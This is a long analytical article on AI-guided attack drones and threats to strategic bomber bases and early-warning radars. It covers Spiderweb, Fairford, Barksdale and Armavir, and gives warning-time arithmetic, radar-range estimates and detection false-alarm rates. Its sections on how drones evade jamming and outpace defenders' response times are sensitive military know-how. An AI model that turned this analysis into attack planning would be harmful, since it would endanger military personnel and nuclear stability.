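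In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed group that supports defence technology, ran a more controlled test. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle twice, and six did, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. The ministry recommended those six for procurement.

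The ministry published neither the total number of hits nor results for pilots flying the same course by hand, but the pass mark allows a rough check of the CSIS figure. Suppose every attempt by every company had the same chance of success, p. The chance of at least two hits in three is then p²(3 − 2p). At 75 per cent, the middle of the CSIS range, a company would pass about 84 per cent of the time, so about six of seven should pass. At 50 per cent, six or more would pass only about one time in 16. At 15 per cent, almost no company would pass. The test therefore fits the CSIS figure quite well, at least for conditions on a test range. The ministry mentioned no jamming, decoys or bad weather, and the companies presumably sent their best equipment.

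The ministry also said that the number of AI-guided hits had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. That number could rise without any change in accuracy if units flew more of these drones. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) adds that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that the armed forces use over 70 AI or machine-vision systems against targets. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but none of these measurements suggests a gain of more than about eightfold.

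A higher hit rate is especially useful to an attacker who must smuggle in every drone. CSIS found that units with autonomous navigation often needed one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. If that held for parked aircraft, an attacker could threaten the same number of bombers with far fewer drones, and perhaps fewer trucks. But the published figures come mainly from attacks on vehicles and troops near the front. Parked bombers do not move, so pilots should hit them more often without help, and the software would add less.

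Guidance software is also limited in how precisely it can hit a chosen part of a target. Operators told CSIS in early 2025 that the software would probably hit a tank or trench somewhere, but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point. Because the explosive charge is small and a bomber is some 50 metres across, the point of impact can determine whether a strike destroys the aircraft or leaves it repairable.

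### Drones that pick their own targets, and drones that work together

Drones that choose their own targets exist mostly as demonstrations and plans. When CSIS visited The Fourth Law, terminal guidance was the first of five steps on its road map, and automatic targeting was still in testing. In October 2026 Azhnyuk told NPR that drones making their own decisions about targets were imaginable "some years in the future". At least one drone has already come close. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Swedish drone selected and struck a target, relying on a map that a person had drawn. One successful strike shows that this is possible, but not how often such a drone would pick the wrong object.

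Coordination between drones has advanced least. In a true swarm, the drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves, and CSIS found only small-scale experiments of this kind in Ukraine. In 2026 the British Army spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones that Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, had developed with industry. The number of drones alone is a poor guide to progress, since a single operator at the US Naval Postgraduate School kept 50 small aircraft in the air together for almost ten minutes in 2015.

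Swarming would help a covert attacker by reducing the number of pilots needed. For Spiderweb, Ukraine had to bring together more than a hundred pilots, connect each to the right drone and keep all of them quiet. A dozen people could keep the secret more easily. For now, easier training is a more realistic benefit. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

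### What is left to jam

A remotely piloted drone usually depends on two radio signals that a defender can jam, or drown in noise: satellite navigation, and the link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. A drone can navigate without satellites by matching the ground to stored images, and terminal guidance removes the need for the pilot's link once the drone has locked on to its target. Many Russian jammers protect only the immediate surroundings of a valuable object, so a drone that locks on before it enters that area can keep going after the link fails. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said that a strike at 20 kilometres, on what looked like a Russian tank, would have been impossible without this kind of help.

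AI is only one way around jamming. Some short-range drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The Spiderweb attack used Russia's own mobile phone network, which the air bases were not ready to block. Defenders can respond to the use of phone networks, for instance by arranging to shut down nearby masts in an emergency, but no radio jammer can interrupt a camera and a computer inside the drone. This is the strongest reason to think that AI makes air bases harder to defend, even if it played little part in Spiderweb.

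Most pilots, however, still need a link until the drone locks on, and that link can be disrupted. Ukraine's mid-range drones, which strike 50 to 300 kilometres behind the front, rely on Starshield, the military-grade version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield connections in Ukraine began to drop out whenever a terminal moved faster than about 100 miles an hour. Normal service returned on 24 October, but the limit came back in November. By the end of that month it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory (TechRadar, *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit*, 2026). SpaceX denied imposing any limit, and Elon Musk and the US government each said that the other controlled the speed.

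The limit severely affected drones that needed a satellite link while moving fast. Flying slower made drones easier to shoot down, some heavy types could not fly that slowly, and units lost others when the connection failed in mid-flight. Short-range FPV drones, which use ordinary radio, were barely affected. A correspondent cited by TechRadar wrote that the limit had shut down the mid-range campaign almost at once, though Ukrainian officers in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* described a gradual loss of efficiency.

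This is hard to reconcile with Axe's claim that AI guidance had "largely solved" the jamming problem. If mid-range drones could operate without pilots, a slow connection would not have grounded them. The military analyst Michael Kofman told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that 99 per cent of the systems in Ukraine were "at best semi-autonomous" and that people usually operated them remotely. That was an offhand estimate, but the response to the speed limit supports his point. Software had taken over guidance for the last few hundred metres, but pilots still had to get the drone there.

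Neither Starlink nor Starshield works over Russian territory, so the drones that damaged two Tu-95s at Engels-2, a bomber base inside Russia, must have navigated by other means. Mint reports that Ukrainian teams have also used HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that does work inside Russia, including to hunt for ballistic-missile launchers. HiSKY needs specialists on hand during the mission, so Ukraine is likely to keep it for valuable targets, which would surely include strategic bombers.

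### How much Spiderweb owed to AI

Ukrainian accounts point to human operation of the drones. Zelenskyy said that each of the 117 drones had its own pilot, and an SBU source told Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, that the technology allowed people to control them in real time from thousands of kilometres away. Michael Winberg, a master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces, studied the released video for *We have the technology!* and concluded that the drones first flew a planned route using satellite navigation, then waited until a pilot took over and steered each one to an aircraft. Janes likewise judged that operators probably took manual control near the targets.

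The main official evidence for AI is one statement from the SBU, quoted by Janes. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", with the warhead detonating automatically on contact with a designated target. Hobbyists' autopilots have followed stored routes for years, and Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes the drones' ability to stay on course to a program of this kind, which anyone can download. Winberg points out that a drone flying to a spot where a bomber usually parks would look as if it had recognised the bomber. The SBU's wording is compatible with the use of recognition software but does not describe any.

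The claim that AI was trained on museum aircraft has weaker support. On the day of the attack, Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* relayed a claim by Clash Report, a Turkish social media account, that Ukrainian military intelligence had scanned Russian bombers and trained AI to recognise and dive on them. Winberg found that Clash Report had given no source. Military intelligence is also a different agency from the SBU, which ran the operation. Chatham House and the Council on Foreign Relations both repeated the story but attributed it to unspecified reports, so their repetition adds little to its credibility. The story is plausible, since a museum in Poltava has both types of bomber, but Winberg saw "very little, if any" evidence in the videos that such software guided the drones.

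By contrast, Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb*, an assessment by a private intelligence firm, treats the attack's success as a sign that Ukraine had "highly likely" built basic AI targeting into its drones. Yet the success rate looks much like that of ordinary pilots. In the most generous independent reading of the video, drones attacked 25 aircraft, which gives a rate of 21 per cent for the 117 drones. The comparison is rough, because several drones may have attacked the same bomber, one truck burned with its load, and the SBU may have held back some footage. The poor result at Dyagilevo is also hard to reconcile with software that reliably recognised parked bombers.

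AI target recognition probably contributed little or nothing to the loss of about a dozen aircraft. The autopilot contributed more, because it flew part of the route and kept some drones flying when the link dropped. Nobody outside the SBU can say how many drones finished their flights without a pilot, or whether any of those destroyed a bomber. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, credits the result to planning, creativity and deception, while the SBU's head, Maliuk, gave most weight to the combination of agents and equipment. An attacker repeating the operation in late 2026 could add terminal guidance already in mass use and so depend less on the phone network near the base. The attacker would still need the trucks, the warehouse and the people inside the country.

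## How much warning a defender gets

Warning comes in three steps. The defender may learn that someone is preparing an attack, may detect it once it has begun, and then has to judge what the detected object is. The first two steps correspond to the RAND analysts' strategic and tactical warning. The third was easy in their 1961 scenario of 500 bombers crossing the Arctic, because little else looks like that. It is harder with drones, because a few lights over an air base at night could belong to a hobbyist, a spy, an attacker or an airliner on approach.

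### The arithmetic at Belaya

Once an attack has begun, a simple sum gives the usable warning:

usable warning = (detection distance ÷ speed) − (time to identify + time to decide + time to act)

A defender's usable warning time is the time between detecting the drones and their arrival, minus the time the defender needs to respond. If the result is negative, the drones arrive before the defender can respond.

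At Belaya, the Siberian base where Ukraine destroyed seven bombers in June 2025, the truck had stopped about seven kilometres away. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, lists a top speed of 21 metres per second (76 km/h) for its Mavic 3 camera quadcopter and 39 metres per second (140 km/h) for its FPV model. Carrying explosives would probably slow a drone, so the table also includes 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

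| Distance at which the defender notices the drone | At 15 m/s | At 21 m/s | At 39 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km (at launch) | 7 min 47 s | 5 min 33 s | 2 min 59 s |
| 3 km | 3 min 20 s | 2 min 23 s | 1 min 17 s |
| 1 km | 1 min 7 s | 48 s | 26 s |

These times do not yet allow for the second bracket. Suppose the guards need one minute to work out what they are looking at, one to get a decision and one to act on it. These figures are invented, and guards who don't expect an attack would probably take longer. At the middle speed, guards who noticed the drones at launch would have about two and a half minutes left, while guards who noticed them at three kilometres would be 37 seconds too late. At the highest speed, guards would have no time left even if they noticed the drones at launch.

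The assumption that drones are detected at launch has some basis. At one Spiderweb launch site, bystanders saw the drones leaving and threw stones at them. But a sighting like this warns the defender only if a bystander knows whom to call and the person who answers believes the report.

The sum is the warning time for the first drone. If the drones leave a truck one after another, the later ones arrive minutes after the first, so defenders who react only after the first explosion may still save some aircraft. Some responses also take longer than others. Guards can switch on a jammer in seconds if it is already in place and they have permission to use it, but moving a parked bomber takes far longer.

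### Compared with missiles, and with a bomber's take-off

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Standard estimates for a missile fired from a submarine close to the target country are 10 to 15 minutes. Missiles give more warning than quadcopters because satellites can detect them thousands of kilometres away. A missile that flies 10,000 kilometres in half an hour averages about 5,600 metres per second, some 260 times the speed of the Mavic, but it covers more than 1,400 times the seven kilometres at Belaya. The defender therefore has more than five times as long.

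Those missile times shaped how the United States kept its bombers ready during the Cold War. For much of that period, Strategic Air Command kept part of its force on ground alert, with aircraft fuelled and armed and crews living beside the runway, so that the bombers could take off within about 15 minutes of a warning. Bombers on ground alert would probably escape land-based missiles, but they might not escape missiles from a submarine close to the coast. This is one reason that, for several years, the command also kept some bombers in the air.

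The United States took its bombers off continuous alert in September 1991. Preparing a bomber that is not on alert can take hours, because it needs a crew, fuel and checks before it can leave. Loading nuclear weapons takes longer still.

None of these aircraft could take off before a drone launched from seven kilometres away reached them. Even the old alert force, with its planned response time of 15 minutes, would have needed about twice the slowest flight time in the table. Tactical warning of such an attack is therefore close to useless for saving the bombers by getting them airborne, but it still helps the crews operating jammers and guns, if the base has any. In a missile attack, by contrast, a few extra minutes served mainly to get the aircraft away or let a president decide whether to retaliate.

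### Sensors that look for something else

Missile-warning satellites use infrared sensors to detect the hot plume of a large rocket, which burns for minutes. A battery-powered drone gives off very little heat and never climbs above the clouds. The large warning radars scan outwards and upwards for objects rising over the horizon, usually hundreds of kilometres up, so a drone at treetop height a few kilometres from an airfield is outside the area they search.

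Radars that watch for aircraft have a better chance of detecting drones, but a drone's small size shortens the range at which they can do so. The strength of a radar echo is proportional to the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects, and falls with the fourth power of distance. A radar's detection range therefore varies with the fourth root of the target's cross-section. Textbooks give a B-52 a cross-section of roughly 100 square metres and a small quadcopter roughly 0.01. The bomber's is 10,000 times larger, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so a radar that could detect the bomber at 300 kilometres would detect the quadcopter at 30.

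A radar range of thirty kilometres would give ample warning if the drone were alone in a clear sky, but near the ground, trees, hills and hangars block the beam or return much stronger echoes than the drone does. A large bird has about the same radar cross-section as the drone and can fly about as fast. Air-defence radar operators have traditionally filtered out slow objects to remove birds and road traffic, and the filter may remove the drone as well.

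Loosening the filter can cause false alarms, as the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian organisation that warns of air and missile attack, found in February 2023. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, NORAD adjusted its radars to show slower and smaller objects. Within days, fighters shot down three more objects. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

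Responsibility is also split. NORAD gives the US and Canadian governments tactical warning of missile and air attack, but each military service has the main responsibility for protecting its own bases from small drones, according to written testimony that the head of NORAD and US Northern Command gave the Senate in March (Guillot, 2026, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*). Northern Command coordinates the effort and lends equipment. The new sensors on NORAD's list, such as over-the-horizon radar and airborne early warning, are meant mainly to detect bombers and cruise missiles approaching from long range.

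Most of the distance over which a small drone can be detected lies outside the base fence, over land the base does not own. Guillot said at the hearing that defences had so far protected single points and needed to become a network reaching into nearby cities and communities (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Congress had only recently allowed bases to exchange drone information with state and local systems. Until such a network exists, getting the warning time in the top row of the table depends on luck.

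### Vans near Fairford

A defender has so few minutes after launch that most of the useful warning has to come beforehand. Russia had a year and a half to notice the preparations for Spiderweb and missed them. In the autumn of 2026 the United States acted on early warning at RAF Fairford, a base in Gloucestershire from which American bombers had been striking Iran, though it remains unclear what the warning was about.

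Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced in July that any base used to attack Iranian territory was a legitimate target. In mid-September, American and other Western intelligence agencies told US commanders that Fairford might be the target of an Iran-backed attack, according to The Irish Times' *Iranian drone threat prompted withdrawal of US aircraft from British airbase* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

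In the early hours of 27 September, a farmer near the base rang the police about a group of men with several vans. Arab News' *US withdraws all bomber aircraft from UK airbase* describes three vans blocking a road, masked men running away and a fake company logo on at least one vehicle. Police evacuated 85 homes and found petrol in the vans but no explosives. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported speculation that the men had been stealing fuel, which was at a record price in Britain that week.

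A week later the bombers left. There were a dozen of them, according to *US removes B-1 bombers from UK base amid security concerns* (Herbst-Bayliss, 2026). On 4 October the Pentagon confirmed to CBS News that every bomber deployed there was back at its home station (*U.S. military removes bombers from U.K. air base following security incident*). The order was urgent enough that some B-1s took off before the tankers meant to refuel them were in position.

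American officials gave different reasons for the move:

- Unnamed officials told the New York Times that commanders had received new information about a possible drone attack ordered by the Revolutionary Guard, and some thought the plot was loosely modelled on Spiderweb.
- President Trump said "there were some threats" and asked why the bombers should stay. Vice-President Vance called the move a precaution.
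- Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted by McKeon, Ng and Hall, in *US insists RAF Fairford aircraft withdrawal not linked to security fears*, said of the incident with the vans, "I wouldn't directly tie that to the move". He described such movements as routine.

Rubio's account is the hardest to reconcile with the timing. Some of the B-1s had arrived only that week, and a routine rotation does not usually leave before its tankers are ready. But he was speaking about the vans, and his words do not rule out that another threat prompted the withdrawal. An unnamed official told CNN much the same, citing a new, unspecified threat.

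Nobody has shown publicly that anyone planned a drone attack on Fairford. The claim rests on anonymous officials, and police announced finding petrol, not drones. On 27 October prosecutors charged two men, both 24. They accuse one of assisting a foreign intelligence service, which police believe to be Iran's, and the other of approaching a prohibited place on 22 August, five weeks before the vans appeared. Neither charge mentions drones, either in the prosecutors' wording quoted in Burke's *Two men charged after suspected terror plot at RAF Fairford* or in the accounts in Boston 25 News' *2 men charged with UK national security offenses* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Two men charged with national security offences over UK airbase plot* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the Revolutionary Guard had "almost certainly" directed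 the apparent plot, and Iran denies any part in it.

The aircraft were not nuclear bombers either. The B-1 lost its nuclear role in the 1990s, so their departure did not change the nuclear balance. Some B-52s can carry nuclear weapons. Six B-52s were at Fairford until late September, according to Altman (2026), in *B-1B Bombers Make Hasty Departure From England*. They left as part of a larger reduction, and no public evidence links their departure to the threat.

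Even with those gaps, Fairford shows how different the first step is from the second. The commanders had about three weeks between the intelligence warning and the last departures, long enough to move every bomber across the Atlantic. A commander at Belaya who noticed the drones at launch would have had a few minutes. The early warning did not come from radar. It came from intelligence agencies, and then a farmer found the vans. (British media reported that one of the suspects had also alerted officers, which police would not discuss.)

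If anyone was behind the threat, moving the bombers also let them get a dozen bombers out of Europe without launching anything. An enemy could try to produce the same result with a few vans and some seemingly careless phone calls. Israel had warned Germany that the American bases at Ramstein and Spangdahlem were also at heightened risk, which may help explain why the bombers went all the way home. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said that police had arrested more than 50 people over Iran-linked plots in a year. The United States cannot move its aircraft from every base, or every time it receives a warning. RAND analysts distrusted strategic warning in 1956 for much the same reason.

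### Drones over Barksdale

Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana is home to B-52s and to the headquarters of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs America's bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 March 2026, nine days into the American war with Iran, somebody reported a drone over the base, and its commanders told everyone to take shelter. Detecting the drones was easier than working out their purpose, which still had no public explanation months later.

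The most detailed account is *'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted* (Margolin and Katersky, 2026), an ABC News report based on a confidential briefing dated 15 March. According to the briefing, security forces saw several waves of 12 to 15 drones over sensitive parts of the base, including the flight line, where the aircraft are parked. The flights lasted around four hours a day, with none on 13 or 14 March. The drones used long-range control links, resisted jamming and did not have the signals of commercial models. In the briefing's assessment, they were custom-built. They also flew with their lights on, which was one reason for suspecting that the operators might have been testing how the base would respond.

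The Air Force has confirmed part of this. A base spokesman told ABC that the base had detected multiple unauthorised drones that week. Air Force Global Strike Command's *FACT CHECK* acknowledges several incursions that varied in length and in the number of drones. It also says that the shelter order ended later the same morning and mentions a federal investigation. Neither statement confirms the waves of 12 to 15 drones or the technical details. Outlets that repeat the figure, such as DroneXL (2026), took it from the same leaked document.

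The command's "several" incursions and the briefing's waves might be the same events counted differently, if each incursion involved a group of drones. The four-hour flights are harder to explain, because a small battery-powered quadcopter normally stays up for well under an hour. Either the operators sent drones in relays, or they had larger aircraft, or some of what the guards saw was something else. The leaked document is good evidence of what the base believed on 15 March but weaker evidence of what was in the air.

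Northern Command's testimony concerns a different event, although press accounts often treat the two as one. Guillot wrote that in the early hours of the war, which began on 28 February, one of his command's mobile counter-drone kits had "detected and defeated" small drones over a strategic US installation, which he did not name. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern*, that there had been several incursions there and that the team had used jamming. The event came more than a week before the first alarm at Barksdale. It is unknown whether the two were connected, as TWZ's *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home* points out.

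Everything else is guesswork, including who sent the drones. The war made Iran an obvious suspect, and a former Pentagon official told ABC that the flights looked deliberate, but no agency has publicly blamed any country. Guillot testified that it is hard to establish who owns a small drone, and that this complicates any assessment of its purpose.

The effect on the base is also disputed. Bryen (2026), in *Barksdale Airbase Attacked by Sophisticated Drones*, asserts that the flights disrupted B-52 launches against Iran and put an American air base out of action in wartime, which had never happened before, "even in World War II". The historical claim is wrong, because Japan bombed American airfields in Hawaii and the Philippines in December 1941. Global Strike Command says that flying continued "unabated", and a retired general, Dave Deptula, told The Washington Times (2026) that there had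 been no disruption, although he still considered the flights a serious security problem. However, according to the leaked briefing, such incursions require the base to close its flight line. A security officer might count a closure of an hour or two as disruption, while a command that measures completed missions might not. There is no public evidence that any bomber sortie was cancelled.

A commander at Barksdale thus had to decide, during a war, how to respond to drones over nuclear-capable bombers without knowing how many there were, who owned them or what they were for. The base sheltered its people for a morning and then continued operating. That would not have been enough against armed drones, but sending the bombers away would have been an overreaction to flights that, as far as anyone has reported, were unarmed. Determining which kind of flights these were took much longer than the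 few minutes in the table, since the investigation was still open after the flights had stopped.

Defenders also had to wait for equipment. Northern Command can get a counter-drone kit to any American installation within 24 hours, but in March it had only one, with two more on order. A kit requested on the first evening of drone flights could be ready by the second, which helps against someone who returns night after night to watch but not against an attacker who comes only once.

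Guillot told the senators that his forces now defeated about a quarter of the drones they detected over military installations, up from almost none a year earlier. He also said that detections had risen, perhaps partly because there were more sensors. These figures don't measure the odds of stopping an attack, because many of the flights may have been harmless and nobody knows how many drones went undetected.

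### European bases, and sightings that did not hold up

Drones have also been reported at several European sites with a nuclear role. In November 2024, the US Air Force confirmed small drones near its bases in eastern England, including Lakenheath, which analysts expected to receive American nuclear bombs. Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, said drones had flown over Kleine-Brogel on successive nights around the start of November 2025 and a jammer had failed to stop them. On 21 November, Dutch air force personnel fired at what their ministry described as drones over Volkel. Analysts believe both bases store American nuclear bombs. On 4 December, French forces used jammers against reported drones at Île Longue, the home port of France's missile submarines.

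The evidence in all three cases was mostly official testimony. At the time, none of the governments produced a captured drone or an identified pilot, and the Dutch found no wreckage after opening fire. The French prosecutor said nobody had brought a drone down. Trained guards are better witnesses than passers-by, and the Dutch at least were confident enough to shoot. But people who have been told to look for drones are likely to mistake other lights in the sky for them. When the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the specialist site Dronewatch reviewed about 60 reported incidents across Europe from that autumn, they found firm proof of a drone in only a few.

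The same thing happened in the United States soon after the English sightings. Thousands of people in and around New Jersey reported mysterious drones, some near Picatinny Arsenal, a military research site. The Debrief says a joint federal investigation attributed most of the reports to lawful commercial, hobby and police drones and to ordinary aircraft. By then the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips, and only about 100 had given it anything to follow up.

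Those explanations show that a wave of sightings is poor evidence that many drones were present. They don't show that the reports from Kleine-Brogel or Volkel were wrong, since those came from other places and other witnesses. An intelligence officer looking in late 2025 for preparations for a Spiderweb-style attack in Europe would have had to find them among dozens of reports of this quality.

### What software could add to detection, and to error

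Software can give defenders more warning by detecting a drone farther away and identifying it faster. It can extend detection range by picking a faint, moving object out of the clutter and combining data from several sensors. For a drone flying at 21 metres per second, each extra kilometre of detection range adds 48 seconds of warning. Cutting identification time from a minute to ten seconds adds 50. In the three-kilometre case, where the guards were 37 seconds late, either an extra kilometre of range or the faster identification would make them just over ten seconds early.

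Northern Command's kit already relies on this approach. Military Times' *US countered drone threat over ‘strategic’ installation in early hours* (2026) lists an infrared camera system that uses AI to watch in every direction, a trailer with radar and thermal optics, and an AI-assisted jammer, all made by the American company Anduril. Eleven soldiers run the kit. Its performance against a group of fast, low-flying drones is not public.

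A second kind of software analyses sightings over weeks to help work out what they mean. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) reports that some American units were still typing drone sightings into a spreadsheet and summarizing them on a slide for the commander each day. One command sent its data away for two months of analysis and got back a presentation that was already out of date. The Air Force has now extended a contract with Base Operations by up to $2 million. The start-up's software compares flights at different bases for similar paths, timing and signals. The command that first ordered it wants help sorting drone operators into "careless, clueless, or criminal". The case for the product comes largely from the company's chief executive, Cory Siskind, but the need is plausible. If Barksdale had been able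 to compare its first night with the incident of 28 February, it might have learned within hours whether the drones behaved alike.

Detection software's errors are easier to predict than its gains. Siskind quotes Northern Command's head as saying that drone incursions happen once or twice a day at military installations. That is several hundred a year, and nobody has publicly reported that any of them was an armed attack. The software has to distinguish the rare dangerous flight from these and from far more birds, airliners and lawful drones. If it examines 1,000 objects a day around one base and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will raise about one false alarm a day. If a real attack came once in ten years, guards would get about 3,650 false alarms for each true one. Software that made a tenth as many errors would still give them a false alarm every ten days, and most people stop responding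 quickly to an alarm that is almost always false.

Setting the software to raise fewer alarms means missing more drones, and the missed drones may be the dangerous ones. A system trained on commercial drones will identify a custom-built one with the least confidence. Equipment that detects known control signals can miss a drone that uses an unfamiliar link, and a drone flying a stored route may send no signal at all. The Spiderweb drones used the Russian mobile network, where their traffic was mixed with other users' traffic.

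Defenders can also do damage by acting quickly on a wrong identification. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to bring down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, according to lawmakers quoted in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). There is no indication that AI was involved. The military had failed to recognise a drone belonging to another part of its own government, and faster software using the same incomplete list of friendly drones would have made the same mistake sooner.

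Software that looks for patterns can find ones that are not there. It could give a high similarity score to two unrelated incursions at bomber bases if they happened in the same fortnight and the drones used similar off-the-shelf parts. An analyst would have time to check the score in peacetime, but a commander would have only minutes during a war. A commander who receives the score with a recommendation attached may take it as evidence of a coordinated attempt to attack the bomber force.

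## Drone attacks on radars and air defences

When drones wreck a warning radar, the owner keeps all its weapons but knows less about what may be coming, whereas an owner that loses bombers can count the ones it has left. The radar's owner must also work out why the attacker chose the radar. The attacker may have been clearing the way for an ordinary air raid, or may be about to launch an attack that the radar would have detected.

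Losing a radar can also make false alarms harder to dismiss, because commanders lose the evidence a working radar provides when it detects no missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite, dazzled by the setting sun, falsely reported a missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. *EKS*, Hendrickx's history of Russia's warning satellites, says that commanders higher up might have called off the alarm anyway, because ground radars had not confirmed it.

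Suppose satellites raise one false alarm a year and radars wrongly confirm one false alarm in a hundred. If the two kinds of sensor fail for unrelated reasons, a false alarm would pass both checks about once a century. Without the radars, commanders would face a false alarm every year with nothing to check it against. The rates are invented, but the example shows why warning systems use more than one kind of sensor.

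### Armavir and Orsk

In May 2024 Ukraine attacked two sites in the network that warns Russia of a nuclear missile attack. Both have Voronezh radars, fixed installations about as tall as a ten-storey building.

Drones struck the radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 22 or 23 May. The site has two radars, one facing south-west and the other south-east. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, says they have a range of about 6,000 kilometres and cover areas including Crimea, the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf. A satellite image in The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) shows debris and heavy damage at the south-west-facing radar. Photographs from the ground show damage to both radar buildings. Radar arrays are fragile, so even modest damage can put one out of action for a long time.

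*Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) says that the attack damaged at least one of the two radars. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* claims that both shut down immediately, but photographs could not establish that. *Early warning*, an online inventory of Russia's warning systems, lists both radars as operational in 2026, but there is no public confirmation that they resumed work after the attack.

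The attack near Orsk on 26 May probably failed. The single radar there faces south over Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and western China. An image from the next day shows new dark spots, which journalists took for traces of a fire. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported that the resolution was too low to judge any damage to the station. Liang found signs of fire around the facility but no visible damage to the radar. Some later accounts, including Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine flew drones almost to the Urals*, say flatly that the drones hit the radar.

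### What Russia could still detect

Most of the network was untouched. *Early warning* lists working radars at nine other sites, as well as the large missile-defence radar near Moscow. American land-based missiles would arrive over the Arctic, which other radars cover. Armavir matters more for detecting missiles that submarines might fire from the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean.

An article in Responsible Statecraft gives the example of a submarine missile fired at Moscow from the Indian Ocean on a fairly low path, which would arrive in 18 to 19 minutes. The Armavir radar would detect it after about six minutes, or radars at Moscow would after eight or nine if Armavir were out of action. In either case, operators would need another minute or two to be sure of its track. On these figures, Russian leaders would have ten to twelve minutes to decide with Armavir working and seven to ten without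 it. (The article gives six or seven minutes for the second case, which does not quite follow from its other numbers.) Losing Armavir would shorten the decision time by two or three minutes, perhaps a quarter, on that one line of approach.

Satellites might make up for the loss, but it is unclear how well Russia's work. Russia has launched six of its current generation, and *Early warning* counts four that may have been operational in January 2026. It says four are thought to be enough to cover every likely launch area continuously, although reliable detection would probably take ten. Responsible Statecraft, however, says the satellites observe only the American missile fields, and not continuously.

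In early 2026, outside observers disagreed about whether the four satellites still worked. The satellites had stopped making the expected orbit corrections. But all four had begun drifting west at about the same time, around September 2025, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and one observer was still picking up their radio signals. If the satellites are failing, each remaining radar matters more.

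### Why Ukraine did it, and what Washington said

American officials complained to Kyiv within days. An unnamed official quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *U.S. concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024), a reprinted Washington Post report, said the sites had played no part in Russia's war against Ukraine. The official worried that Russia might think it was less able to detect a nuclear attack. At the time, President Biden was deciding whether to let Ukraine fire American weapons into Russia. He soon allowed it, but only against Russian units attacking from just across the border.

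A Ukrainian official told the same newspaper that Ukraine's military intelligence agency was responsible and wanted to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian activity in the south. Asked why that required an attack on Orsk, the official said only that Russia had turned all its capabilities against Ukraine.

Geometry gives the Ukrainian explanation some support at Armavir and none at Orsk. A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line while the Earth curves away beneath it, so distant objects have to be high up before the radar can detect them. The minimum height is roughly

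h ≈ d² ÷ 2R

where d is the distance and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. Crimea is about 500 kilometres from Armavir, which gives a minimum of about 20 kilometres. Pavel Podvig, whom Charter 97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’* (2024) quotes, gave much the same figure. No drone or cruise missile flies that high. The American ATACMS ballistic missiles that Ukraine was then firing at Crimea climb to at most 40 kilometres, by Responsible Statecraft's figure, so the radar might have detected them near the top of their flight.

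Responsible Statecraft concludes that the Armavir radar could not have done so reliably. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thinks it probably could detect some of them, in a narrow sector that includes Crimea. The two views may not differ much, since a radar that can detect a missile for part of its flight may still be little help in shooting it down. Podvig added that Armavir might not even be connected to the air defences in Crimea.

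The radar at Orsk is about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory and faces away from it. Even if it faced that way, it could not detect anything over that territory below about 177 kilometres, which is more than four times as high as an ATACMS flies.

Russia has a much better tool for tracking Ukrainian aircraft in the A-50, the radar plane that Ukrainian drones landed on at Ivanovo during Spiderweb. By the same formula, a radar flying at 10 kilometres has a line of sight to the ground more than 350 kilometres away. The A-50 tracks aircraft and cruise missiles and can direct fighters and missile batteries towards them, but it is not built to warn of a ballistic missile attack. A successful strike on one would have badly hurt Russia's air war but would not have affected its warning of a nuclear missile attack. Press accounts that call both the A-50 and the Armavir radars "early warning"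 obscure this difference.

### Acton's argument

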